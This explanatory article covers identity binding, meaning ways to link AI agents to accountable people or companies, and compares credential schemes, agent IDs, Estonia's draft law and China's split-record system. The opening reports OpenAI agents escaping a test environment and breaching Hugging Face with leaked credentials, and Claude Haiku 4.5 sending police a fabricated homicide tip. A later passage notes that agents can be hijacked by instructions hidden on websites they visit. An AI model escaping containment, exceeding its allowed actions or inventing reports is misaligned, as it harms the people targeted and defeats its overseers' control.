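# Identity binding: linking AI agents to accountable people and companies

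## What identity binding is and the problem it addresses

Identity binding means verifying the identity of a person or organisation and linking it to an AI agent or its actions, so that someone can answer for any harm. An AI agent is software, today usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions in the world, such as buying goods on a website or making phone calls. The law does not treat an agent as a person, so nobody can sue it or hold it to a contract. Anyone it injures has to find a legal person behind it, meaning a human or organisation that can hold legal duties and be sued. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defined identity binding and argued for building such links. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show what happens without these links.

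### Two incidents from July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to share and download. In mid-July 2026, its staff found an intruder in their production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system that carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The staff used their own AI tools to reconstruct the timeline in hours from more than 17,000 logged events. They knew in some detail what the intruder had done, but not who was behind it, or whether it ran on a commercial model with its safeguards broken or on a model that anybody can download. They reported the matter to law enforcement.

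The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and the agents had escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the test environment, and OpenAI had no sign yet that the two events were related. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

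OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint and that the episode was likely to raise questions about liability. The attribution took only four days from the disclosure because OpenAI investigated its own alert and contacted Hugging Face. An owner with something to hide would have done neither, leaving Hugging Face with only a server name and a storage account to trace.

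The other incident did much less harm and took much longer to surface. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real unsolved homicide through a web form run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among several unintended actions, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The company had set the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote as a witness who recalled someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

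The tip went to spam and no investigator acted on it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. Anthropic itself did not know about it for most of that time. *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), from the small news site Novaknown, reports that the company found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but they could hardly have shortened it themselves, because nothing in the message showed that a program had written it, let alone that the program was Anthropic's.

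### The proposal

Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his co-authors define identity binding as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent, or to particular things the agent does. Authenticating an identity means checking that a person or company is who it claims to be. Neither step is much use alone. A checked passport does not help the victim of an agent if nothing connects the passport to the agent, and a link to an unchecked name may not lead to a real person or company.

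They compare identity binding to car registration. A number plate connects a car to an entry in a registry, and the registry connects the entry to a person. Passers-by can note down the plate without learning the person's name. Agents are harder to identify this way because a car is a single object with a plate bolted to it, whereas anyone who runs an agent can start a thousand copies in a minute and shut them down again.

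Chan and colleagues often refer to an agent instance, which is one running copy of an agent with its own user, history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same software can serve different people and behave differently, so it makes little sense to hold one instance's user accountable for what the other does.

A single agent instance may involve several legal persons. Suppose a bakery pays a software firm to run an agent that orders its flour, and the agent relies on a language model hosted by a large AI company. The bakery is the principal, the legal person on whose behalf the agent acts. The software firm is the operator, because it deploys and runs the agent. The AI company is the model vendor, which hosts the model and keeps logs of the agent's calls to it under the software firm's account. In both incidents of July 2026 one company filled all three roles, so the matter was simple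 once that company had noticed. In the bakery's case, each of the three holds different information about what happened. Chan and colleagues think binding can help even where the bound person is only partly responsible. They mention that the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation that employs them might share the blame.

An agent can be linked to an identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only to authorised parties, for instance when somebody needs it for a lawsuit. Or the agent could disclose only a single fact, such as that a real person is responsible for it. This privacy is much of the proposal's appeal, because a rule that every agent must display its user's name would expose many people who have done nothing wrong.

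A stranger who meets an agent also needs a way to tell a genuine link from a forged one. A plain text label is not enough, because anybody can copy it. The standard tool is the digital signature, which uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, which they keep secret, and others can use the public key to check the signature but not to create one. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed this exact message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not reveal who the holder is, so somebody still has to verify the identity of a legal person and tie the key to them.

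Chan and colleagues distinguish identity binding from certification and agent IDs. Certification gives assurance about an agent's properties or behaviour, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data, but doesn't identify who is behind it. An agent ID is a unique identifier for an agent instance. It can also carry the agent's certificates and bound identity, much as a serial number can be used to look up a product's records.

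### What binding is supposed to achieve

The first expected benefit is accountability, which the paper illustrates with scam calls. Language-model agents can place calls over the internet, and if each call carried a tag identifying whoever controls the agent, a victim or the police would have a lead on who was responsible. Anonymity also allows what security researchers call a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many fake identities, for example to swing an online vote. The paper cites a case from US prosecutors in which one person generated music synthetically and streamed it from multiple fake accounts, costing Spotify millions of dollars. Agents make such schemes cheaper to run. If every account had to trace back to a different verified person, an attacker could run only as many accounts as they could recruit people.

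In the scam example, however, the scammer has no reason to tag the call. Binding deters misuse only where those an agent contacts reject agents without it, or at least treat them with more suspicion, so the benefit depends on telephone companies, platforms and websites requiring it.

The second benefit is trust between strangers, which gives honest principals a reason to bind their agents. An honest principal wants its agent to find trading partners, and those partners will deal more readily with the agent if they know they can get redress when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues compare this with ride-hailing, where passengers get into a stranger's car partly because the company has checked the driver's identity. They also suggest that if agents did most of the work of a firm's employees, outsiders might avoid the firm unless at least one human could answer for each agent.

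The third benefit is that identity binding would help courts apply existing law. A contract needs parties, and an AI agent cannot be one. If a purchasing agent agrees to buy ten tonnes of flour and the bakery then denies any connection with it, the seller has to prove that the agent was acting for the bakery. A bound identity would be evidence of that. Chan and colleagues call it a starting point, which seems right, since the bakery could admit that the agent was its own and still argue that it never authorised an order of that size. Courts have long dealt with employees and representatives who exceed their authority, but they can only settle such a dispute once they know whom the agent represented.

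The arguments for all three benefits are analogies with cars, drivers and bank customers. The analogies are sensible, but they do not show how much binding would reduce fraud or how much trade it would make possible.

### Why not simply train the agent better

Most research on safe agents tries to change the agent itself, by training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. Chan and colleagues want that work to continue, but they also argue for agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with others. They compare the two approaches to road safety measures. Driver training changes how a person drives, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras affect all drivers, whether or not they are well trained.

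Part of their argument is that developers cannot yet train models to resist hostile inputs reliably, so a business that wants to deal with somebody else's agent needs some other assurance. Training also depends on developers and users choosing to apply it, and people who mean harm can modify and run their own agents. Even a well-behaved agent has to deal with agents that other people built for other purposes, and its training cannot control how those agents behave.

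The incidents of 2026 fit this argument fairly well. OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' trained restraint by reducing their refusals, so that it could measure what they could do. Anthropic's model had instructions, but they left a gap. In response, Anthropic is changing its training, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, and has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

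An agent may still be able to get around a measure that sits outside it. OpenAI's isolated test environment was such a measure, and the agents got through it. Identity binding has the same weakness if an agent can steal another agent's keys or leave its own behind.

### How far logins, bank checks and IP addresses go

Part of what identity binding requires already exists. When an agent shops through its user's account, the shop attributes the purchase to that account by default. Many services provide this kind of access through OAuth, a protocol that lets a program act on someone's account with a token instead of the password. Banks go further, because know-your-customer rules require them to establish a customer's legal identity before opening an account.

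Chan and colleagues find several places where these systems stop:

- An account often leads only to a pseudonym. A service that asks for nothing beyond an e-mail address cannot name a legal person.
- A token belongs to one service. It cannot connect what an agent did at a shop with what the same agent did elsewhere, and it cannot connect a sub-agent, which an agent starts up to handle part of a task, with the agent that started it.
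- When two agents deal with each other directly, there is no comparable system to authenticate either of them.
- Logins identify users. They have no place for an insurer or an overseer who has taken on some of the responsibility.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents got in partly by using Hugging Face users' login credentials, which they had found exposed on the public internet. Anyone relying on the login records alone would have suspected those users. A login shows that someone presented the right token, which is weak evidence of who is acting when agents search for tokens and try them.

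Investigators can also use an IP address, the number that routes internet traffic to a device or network. Internet providers can match an address to a subscriber and may share the match in a criminal investigation. But addresses change, and several people can share one, so an address may not single out an agent instance. It can still corroborate other evidence, as the OpenAI server name did on 20 July once the two companies had something to compare it with.

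### What the proposal leaves open

Chan and colleagues present identity binding as a research direction and ask which actions people can and should link to an identity. They think linking every mouse click is probably infeasible, and they ask whether groups of actions would be a better unit. In the Philadelphia incident the natural unit was one submitted form, while at Hugging Face it was thousands of small steps from many short-lived environments, and most of those steps would have meant little on their own.

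They also ask how binding could build on digital identity systems that people already use, such as national digital wallets, which hold official documents on a phone, or single sign-on accounts, which work across many websites. Reuse would save a lot of work if systems designed for a person at a screen can be extended to software that acts when no one is present.

Their last question is who may request an identity that an intermediary holds, and when the intermediary should disclose it. Hugging Face had a very strong claim because an intruder was in its servers. A police department that wants to know who sent an anonymous tip is a harder case, because the next tip may come from a frightened witness who used an agent to write it. Chan and colleagues accept that binding may be wrong for some uses of agents. They mention legal recourse as one ground for a request but do not settle the others.

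## How to link an agent to a verified person or company

In practice, checking an identity and linking it to an agent takes eight steps. Somebody chooses the legal person to link to the agent, and a trusted party verifies that person's identity. The agent creates a pair of keys, and a registry records the public one. An issuer then signs a credential, which is a verifiable digital statement that the key belongs to an agent linked to a verified person. The agent presents the credential when it acts, the service it deals with keeps a record, and the issuer revokes the credential if something goes wrong.

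Suppose Ruth lets out twenty holiday flats and runs a separate agent for each to answer guests, book cleaners and order supplies. One night a thief copies the private key of the agent for flat 7.

### Choosing and checking the legal person

Ruth is the obvious person to bind her agents to, since she owns them and runs them for her own business. The bakery that hired a software firm to order its flour could bind the agent to itself, to the firm that operates the agent, to the employee who gives the instructions, or to an insurer that has agreed to cover losses. A sensible default is whoever can both stop the agent and pay for the harm it does, which usually means a company rather than its employee. An insurer can pay but can't stop the agent, so it makes more sense as a second link than as the only one.

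In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) would accept anything from an e-mail account to a robust digital identity for the identity check, depending on the setting. An e-mail account is enough for an agent that reads a calendar, but it may not identify anyone who can be sued.

The other choice is how often to check. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) helped to build a national system in China, which they describe in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, written before the system's launch. A person passes a face check once and can then link any number of agents, while companies go through the state's register of organisations. With this system, Ruth would go through one check instead of twenty. But a person who takes money to pass the check for somebody else can also link any number of agents.

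### The key and the credential

Each of Ruth's agents creates its own key pair and keeps the private key. The registry must make sure that the public key it records comes from her agent. If an attacker could substitute a different key during registration, Ruth would be held responsible for an agent that isn't hers.

Giving all twenty agents the same key would save her effort, but a signature would then show only that one of her agents had acted, and a single theft would compromise all of them. It is safer to keep the credentials away from the agents. *AI Identity* (2026) describes vaults that store the credentials and give callers only a reference to them. An intruder who took over an agent could still misuse the reference while in control, but could not steal the key.

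The issuer also has to decide what the credential contains and how long it lasts. It can leave out Ruth's name and confirm only that a verified person stands behind the agent. A short lifetime limits the damage from theft but means more renewals. Suppose one body checks Ruth's identity and a separate registry issues the credentials. The parties then hold the following:

| Party | Holds | Does not hold |
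|---|---|---|
| Identity checker | Ruth's name and the result of her check | The list of her agents |
| Registry | A reference to the check, twenty public keys, the status of each credential | Ruth's name, any private key |
| Agent for flat 7 | Its own private key and credential | The keys of the other nineteen |
| Linen supplier | The credential, the signed orders, its own log | Ruth's name, unless the order gives it away |

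A bank or a login provider could do both the first two jobs. This would be simpler, but one organization would then hold the whole link.

### What an agent ID contains

The credential needs an agent ID to refer to. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an ID made up of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier could combine a code for the system, shared by all its instances, with a code for the particular instance. Attributes can cover the agent's past incidents, documentation, instructions, memory, and relationships to other agents. For a first version, they suggested only the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or were created by it. They thought a user's identity might belong in the ID only where the stakes are high, as when a company's agent deals with critical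 infrastructure. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues shifted the emphasis to the certificates and bound identity that an ID can carry.

A supplier that receives an ID has to rule out three kinds of fraud. Someone may have altered the ID on the way, which encrypted connections protect against. Someone may have made up the ID and attributed it to a respectable issuer, which the supplier can detect by checking the issuer's signature. Or an agent may be presenting a genuine ID that belongs to a different agent, as Ruth's thief does, and this is harder to rule out. Even when all three checks succeed, the supplier still has to trust the issuer, which may have made mistakes.

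### Linking a session, a call or a message

Flat 7's agent may exchange hundreds of messages with a supplier in a week, and someone has to decide which of them can be traced to Ruth. He et al. distinguish four levels. A service can require no proof, one proof when the agent connects, a fresh proof with each call (a single request, such as an order for forty towels), or a signature on every message as well. The stricter levels make more actions traceable, and they also let a service link everything the same agent has done there over time.

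The Chinese system links an agent to a person or company for each individual call, and only for services that require accountability. This seems like a good default. An agent would need a link to place an order, for example, but not to read a price list. When two agents negotiate a contract, signing each message is worth the effort because either side can later prove what the other offered.

Linking calls also avoids part of the difficulty with mouse clicks, because the service asks for proof only when the agent places an order. It doesn't help when a service never asks for proof. The Philadelphia police form accepted tips without any credential, so even a perfectly bound agent could have sent the same false tip and left no better trace.

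The service has to keep the proof with its log. If it deletes the proof after a week and a dispute starts after a month, the binding is of little use. Banks already keep records for periods set by law, and other services would need a similar rule.

### The stolen key

At two in the morning, the thief uses flat 7's key to order linen for delivery to another address. The supplier accepts the order because the signature is valid. At nine, Ruth sees the confirmation and alerts the registry, which marks that credential as revoked. Any service that checks the credential's status with each call will then reject the thief's next order. The other nineteen agents keep working, and flat 7's agent can register a new key without Ruth repeating her identity check.

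Revoking the credential does not cancel the linen order. It also does not stop the thief at a service that checked the credential only once, at the start of a session that is still open, or at a service that checks only the expiry date. The example token in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, stays valid for 24 hours. With a token like that, the thief could keep using services that check only the date until the following night. If the thief also copied Ruth's card number from the agent's memory, only her bank can help.

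Meanwhile the supplier's records point to Ruth. He et al. argue that nobody can attribute an action to an innocent person unless the key of that person's agent signed it. But the key of Ruth's agent did sign the order, and their threat model excludes theft of a person's own keys. Ruth needs other evidence, such as the time of her report, the delivery address, or the absence of the order from her agent's own log. Chan et al. warned in 2024 that relying too much on insecure IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to defend themselves, and that an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation. Any law that makes a signature binding on the agent's owner should let the owner contest it with such evidence.

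### Sub-agents and copies

Suppose flat 7's agent starts three sub-agents to compare the prices of cleaners. In the Chinese system, sub-agents that run through the same connecting software use the parent's key, so Ruth has nothing more to register. But their signatures are then identical to the parent's, so an investigator can trace a harmful call to the group, and therefore to Ruth, but not to the agent that made it. This makes it much harder to find out what went wrong.

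The alternative is to give each sub-agent its own ID, with a link to the agent that created it. The 2024 paper on IDs describes a case where an agent directs sub-agents, perhaps hosted by several companies, to make scam calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent. According to the paper, IP addresses might also lead the police to that agent, so IDs might only save time. Tracing by ID also depends on every company in the chain supporting the links.

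According to *AI Identity*, no widely deployed token format contains a chain of delegation that others can verify cryptographically. OAuth, for example, assumes that a person is present to give consent and that authority passes once, from one program to one service. But agents act long after their user has left and call many services for a single task.

An ID system also needs rules for copied agents. If Ruth reloads a saved agent, Chan and colleagues would let it keep its ID, because its past incidents still help to explain its behaviour. If she runs two versions from the same saved point, each should get a new ID linked to their common ancestor. A retrained model also needs a new system code. These rules work only if the company hosting the agent can see the copying. A user can lose the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session. To catch this, the company would have to compare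 its users' inputs, which would seriously intrude on their privacy for a modest benefit.

Standards bodies are still deciding what an agent's identifier should refer to. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, discussed the question at its 127th meeting in November 2026. The identity consultant Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants discussed how OAuth's identifiers blur the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Ruth's twenty agents run the same software, and so may the agents of ten thousand other landlords. The maker needs to identify the software to withdraw a faulty version, while the registry needs to identify the instance to revoke flat 7's credential.

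Flanagan also cautions that a service may need neither. If it can verify that an agent has authority to place an order, it does not always have to know who gave that authority. This is a fair point about routine transactions, but it is less convincing for anything that might end in court, where somebody will have to find out who authorized the agent.

### Delegation through web logins

South and colleagues, who include Chan, base binding on existing login systems. Ruth logs in through a provider, as she might use a Google account to log in to another website, and registers her agent with that provider. The agent then carries three tokens. One describes Ruth, one describes the agent, and the third, signed by Ruth, authorises the agent to act for her. This delegation token refers to the other two, so a thief cannot simply attach it to a different agent's ID. It also sets out what the agent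 may do and when the permission ends.

Limits on what an agent can do matter as much as the identity behind it. An agent with Ruth's card number can spend whatever the card allows. South and colleagues propose that she instead authorise it to use particular booking services, which store the card and enforce a spending limit. They also want such limits written in a structured form that ordinary software can enforce, because a language model may misinterpret a plain English instruction or be tricked.

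This approach is attractive because websites already have the software for this kind of login. However, the central provider may be able to log which services Ruth's agents use. South and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the tokens with credentials that the agent can show directly and that disclose only the facts a service needs.

### Proving which code ran

A signature shows that someone had the key, but not which program used it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called BAID to close this gap. BAID includes a fingerprint of the agent's code in the agent's ID and records the ID on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The agent then produces zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its private inputs.

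The first proof shows that the operator's face matches a stored template. The second shows that the agent's settings match the registered ones. A further proof covers each turn of the agent's work, including whether the replies it used came from the model vendor's server. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can drop or reorder a step unnoticed.

Lin and colleagues measured a prototype on an ordinary computer with an Apple M1 chip. The face proof took 15 seconds, the settings proof 31 seconds, and each of three turns between 38 and 40 seconds. Proving took about 160 seconds in total, while running the program itself took less than a tenth of a second. Checking the last and longest proof, which was about 1.2 megabytes, took 93 milliseconds. On a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, registering a user took about 390,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work,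 and registering an agent took about 508,000. Registering Ruth and her twenty agents would take about 10.5 million.

Forty seconds a turn is tolerable for a weekly linen order but far too slow for a guest who is locked out. BAID would stop a thief who has the key but runs a different program, but not someone who feeds malicious instructions to the genuine program, because the proof would correctly show that the registered code had run. The face check proves only that two sets of facial measurements are similar enough, so the device must guarantee that one of them came from a live camera. Requiring the owner to show her face before every sensitive action also limits how much she can delegate.

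### Identifiers for organisations

Much of the system for checking companies' identities already exists. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes, called LEIs, that identify the parties to financial transactions. It has also developed a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI. GLEIF authorises issuers, which verify an organisation and give it a credential. The organisation can then issue credentials to people who act for it in particular roles. A company could extend this chain to an agent's key with one more signature. A supplier could then follow the signatures from the agent to the bakery and from the bakery to GLEIF.

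This suits trade between firms, where neither side usually needs to hide its name. It does not cover private individuals, and it shows only which organisation an agent represents, not what the agent's code did. The three designs can be combined. A login-based delegation could use a company's verifiable identifier and add a BAID-style proof for the few actions that justify the wait. For most services, login-based delegation looks like the place to start because it requires the least from them.

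### Estonia's agent code

Estonia is trying to do part of this by law. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, that the government is doing this so that people do not have to hand a bot their entire digital identity. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, points out that people already use agents to review bank balances and buy flights, sometimes with their card details, and argues that the state should regulate such uses. Under her proposal, a shared register would link an "agent code" to a person, and authorities could look up whom an agent was acting for. Vahtras says the code would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give the agent an identity of its own.

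Her example better supports a spending limit at the airline's website, which would reduce the loss if someone stole a card number from an agent's memory. A code in the register would not make the number harder to steal.

Officials allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the business newspaper Деловые ведомости. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). He said the agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable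 to the national ID card. If the agent's security were weaker than the card's and users gave it broad authority, overall security could fall.

Ansper's objection is important because a code in a register covers only the identity check and the registration. Without a key, an agent cannot prove that the code is its own, and anyone who learns the code can present it as their own.

The plan has also narrowed. At first it would have let individuals and companies register agents, with several agents per person. Now only individuals can take part in the first stage, with one agent each, and the government will assess the results before going further. That is a reasonable way to run a trial, but it leaves out the bakery, and Ruth would have to choose one flat.

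No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had. The cabinet still approved the bill, which amends the Public Information Act, on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The bill goes to parliament next, and no vote had been reported by early December.

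### Who would demand binding

A credential is useful only if services ask for it. As He and colleagues note, binding is voluntary under current Chinese law, so the pressure to bind depends on how many services require it. Payment services seem most likely to require it first, because banks must already identify their customers and want to prevent fraud. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested requiring IDs for large transactions and for services that let agents contact people. For other uses, they preferred to let agents without an ID use a service at a limited rate.

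Platforms that sell work have a commercial reason to link agents to accountable people. A customer who hires a freelancer online may well get an agent, and will pay more readily if a person is responsible for the result. Single sign-on providers could then spread the practice to the websites that accept their accounts. South and colleagues add that the company hosting an agent could register it automatically when the user creates it, which would save the user most of the effort.

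A website that serves both humans and agents can require IDs from agents only if it can tell the two apart, and the puzzles and behavioural tests usually used for this are becoming less reliable. People who run agents on their own computers also need an easy way to get an ID. Otherwise they will lose access to services or have to move to a large hosting company. Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates for websites, is a promising model, although it verifies control of a web address and not a legal identity.

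Wider use would also make IDs more valuable to attackers. Chan and colleagues point out that attackers could use leaked activity logs to learn which agents are worth attacking and which services those agents use most. An attacker who learns that flat 7's agent checks the same price-comparison site every Monday can hide instructions on that site. The agent might then hand over guests' details or make a payment. Advertisers could use the same information to influence what the agent buys. Giving the agent a different identifier at each service would make the logs harder to combine, but it would also stop a new supplier from looking up the agent's past incidents.

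## Who should be able to learn the identity behind an agent

Ruth lets her flats under her own name, so a supplier that discovers she is behind an agent learns very little. Other people have more to lose. Chan and colleagues warn that security flaws could expose the identity records, and that less anonymity could lead to doxxing (publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them), deter whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. They think even the threat of losing anonymity could have these effects. For example, a nurse might want her agent to send a regulator evidence that her hospital falsifies records. If she doesn't trust a promise to keep her identity confidential, she may decide against it because a file links the agent to her, even if nobody ever opens that file.

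An agent's traffic can also reveal more about a person than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan contrasts visiting a few airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request contains the person's aims, their constraints and the decisions they are willing to delegate, and no company involved needs all of it. Flanagan worries that the information that services exchange in order to trust an agent could let them connect a person's activities across different parts of life. Hiding the person's name therefore only partly protects them, because much of the harm comes from combining records.

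### Disclosing everything, or almost nothing

In the simplest arrangement, the agent tells everyone it deals with who it represents. This suits companies, and it lets an injured party sue without asking anyone's permission. It works badly for Flanagan's traveller. The airline needs her name for the ticket, but the six comparison sites her agent consulted first do not, and they would all learn that she was planning a trip.

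At the other extreme, the agent proves only that some real person is responsible for it. For this option, Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Adler and colleagues on personhood credentials. The comparison sites would then learn almost nothing about the traveller. If issuers gave each person only one credential, and a site could recognise when someone used it twice, the proof would also make it hard for one person to pose as many. But it doesn't help anyone the agent has harmed unless some party can use the proof to identify the person responsible, because the victim needs to know whom to sue.

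The technical format can also reveal more than the user intends. The European Union's digital identity wallet lets people hold their credentials and choose which facts to show, and EU law forbids issuers to track them without permission. He and colleagues, whose own design competes with this approach, point out that the wallet's credential formats repeat the same issuer signature each time a credential is shown. An issuer that obtained a website's records could recognise its signature and work out who had visited.

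### Pseudonyms and intermediaries

A pairwise pseudonym is an identifier for a person that differs for each service. A shop can use it to recognise a returning customer, but two shops cannot use it to match their records. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose such a system, based on a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. An agent would register with a third party, which would link the agent to a principal and issue the pseudonym. Those who deal with the agent could ignore its identity, confirm only that a pseudonym exists, or look up particular items in a profile registered in advance. An agent might have to show its authorisation or name its principal to transfer a large sum, but show nothing to compare prices.

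Matching the check to the risk is sensible, but the proposal leaves a lot to the registry's discretion. Hadfield and colleagues want the principal's identity to be a standard item in the profile. Shops that make money from customer data have a reason to ask for it, and if shops routinely do so, the pseudonym will protect nobody. The proposal also allows counterparties to trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", but elsewhere it allows the release of sensitive data only through due process of law, so it is unclear whether a registry employee or a judge would decide.

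Identity escrow, in which a third party holds the name and releases it only under set conditions, depends on the same choice. Chan and colleagues suggest that this intermediary could either reveal the name or use it on somebody's behalf. The second option deserves more attention than it gets, because it can settle a claim without revealing the name. If the traveller's agent damages a hotel's booking system and the hotel wants €80, the intermediary could forward the bill, and most people would probably pay it. The hotel would need her name only if she refused. But the intermediary holds the entire link between the agent and her, so a single theft, bribed employee or improper demand is enough to expose her.

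Cryptography can divide that power. In a threshold scheme, the name stays encrypted until enough keyholders cooperate, for example any three of five. He and his colleagues credit a 2006 scheme by Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath in which several parties help unmask a user but only the police learn the name, and they concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than their own design. But a threshold scheme is harder to run. Institutions across a country would have to manage, replace and recover keys, and a legitimate investigation would stall if too few keyholders were available. The keyholders would also probably be state appointees, and a government that appoints all five could pressure three of them to cooperate.

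### China's two-agency design

In the Chinese system that He and colleagues helped to build, two government bodies each hold part of the link to the underlying identity. The first author runs a company that co-developed the platform and owns part of the joint venture operating it. Their account is unusually frank about the system's defects, but outsiders can't check it because the system is closed.

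Suppose Mei, who lives in Chengdu, sells used cameras through an agent. She starts in an app from the State Information Center, a public institution attached to China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry. The service checks her face and sends the Center only a confirmation and a reference number. The number stays the same whenever Mei deals with the Center, but any other organisation would receive a different one. The Center links her agent's key to the number and issues a credential that contains neither the number nor her name. The national internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent a public address that looks like an e-mail address.

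A buyer then pays Mei's agent 6,000 yuan for a lens that never arrives. The marketplace required proof of binding for the sale, so it has a record of which agent made the sale. The buyer complains, and a legal authority takes up the case. It orders the Center to hand over the agent's reference number and then orders the ministry's service to identify whose number it is, so only the authority sees both answers.

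| Party | Holds after binding | Learns when the authority traces Mei |
|---|---|---|
| Police ministry's identity service | Mei's identity and her reference number | That an authority asked about the number, but not which agent it concerned |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agent's key and address | That an authority asked about the agent, but not Mei's name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, key and current location online | Nothing |
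| Marketplace | Records of the agent's calls | Nothing, unless the authority tells it |
| Legal authority | Nothing | The agent, the reference number and Mei's identity |

Splitting the records is better than keeping one database with rules about who may look at it. The Center's records list agents without names and the ministry's list names without agents, so a thief who copied only one set could not link the two. The marketplace has no record of Mei's identity to leak or sell. Security researchers have long objected to giving governments special access to private data, partly because the means of access becomes a target for attackers. He and colleagues argue that the split answers this objection, but admit that it does not answer another, that building such access makes it normal.

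They used a mode the ministry's service already had, which returns a reference number instead of a name. This was easy, whereas threshold cryptography would have required rebuilding a national identity service.

### What the design gives up

Both agencies belong to the same state, and the Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. No technical control would block an improper request, or a request for everyone's records at once if the law allowed it. He and colleagues call this the model's principal limitation. They allow law enforcement as well as courts to trace agents, and China's police belong to the ministry that holds the names. The barrier may therefore be even lower in a police investigation, where the Center's half may be the only real obstacle.

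Auditing is weak for a related reason. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently join the two logs into a complete record of a trace, because that body would then hold both halves. Publishing totals would avoid part of this problem. If the Center handed over fifty reference numbers one year and fifty thousand the next, the public could see the increase without learning anyone's name. The authors recommend publishing such statistics, holding regular reviews after which tracing powers lapse unless renewed, and adding independent oversight, which they say the system still needs.

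Neither agency would tell Mei about the trace. Only the legal authority could, and according to the paper, most states don't notify people in such cases. She can hardly contest a mistaken or abusive trace she doesn't know about.

The design also leaves Flanagan's worry largely unresolved. The agent uses the same address everywhere, so services can pool their records and build a profile of it. The profile has no name attached, but if the agent books appointments for one household, its records soon reveal which household it serves. The Center can also link all of Mei's agents, because they share her reference number. A separate number for each agent would prevent this, but it would complicate tracing and make it harder to block all her agents at once.

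Platforms have the opposite complaint, that they can't tell which agents belong to the same person. If the marketplace bans the agent that cheated the buyer, Mei can link a new one and return the same day. The Center can block her across all services, but its rules let it act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency. He and colleagues say that nobody has settled which agencies qualify or whether Mei could appeal. A pairwise pseudonym for each service would be a better tool. The marketplace would see one code for all of Mei's agents and could ban her without learning her name or matching her with customers elsewhere. It could also link all her agents on its own site, but that seems acceptable for a business that handles other people's money.

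### Where this leaves the victim

If only an authority can trace an agent to the person behind it, a buyer whose lens never arrives can't find out by himself who cheated him. He has to persuade the authority to start a trace, and the police may not have much time for a missing lens. Proponents of this model accept that drawback to protect privacy, because if victims could look up a name themselves, curious companies would do so just as readily. They say that anyone who finds this argument unconvincing should reject the model.

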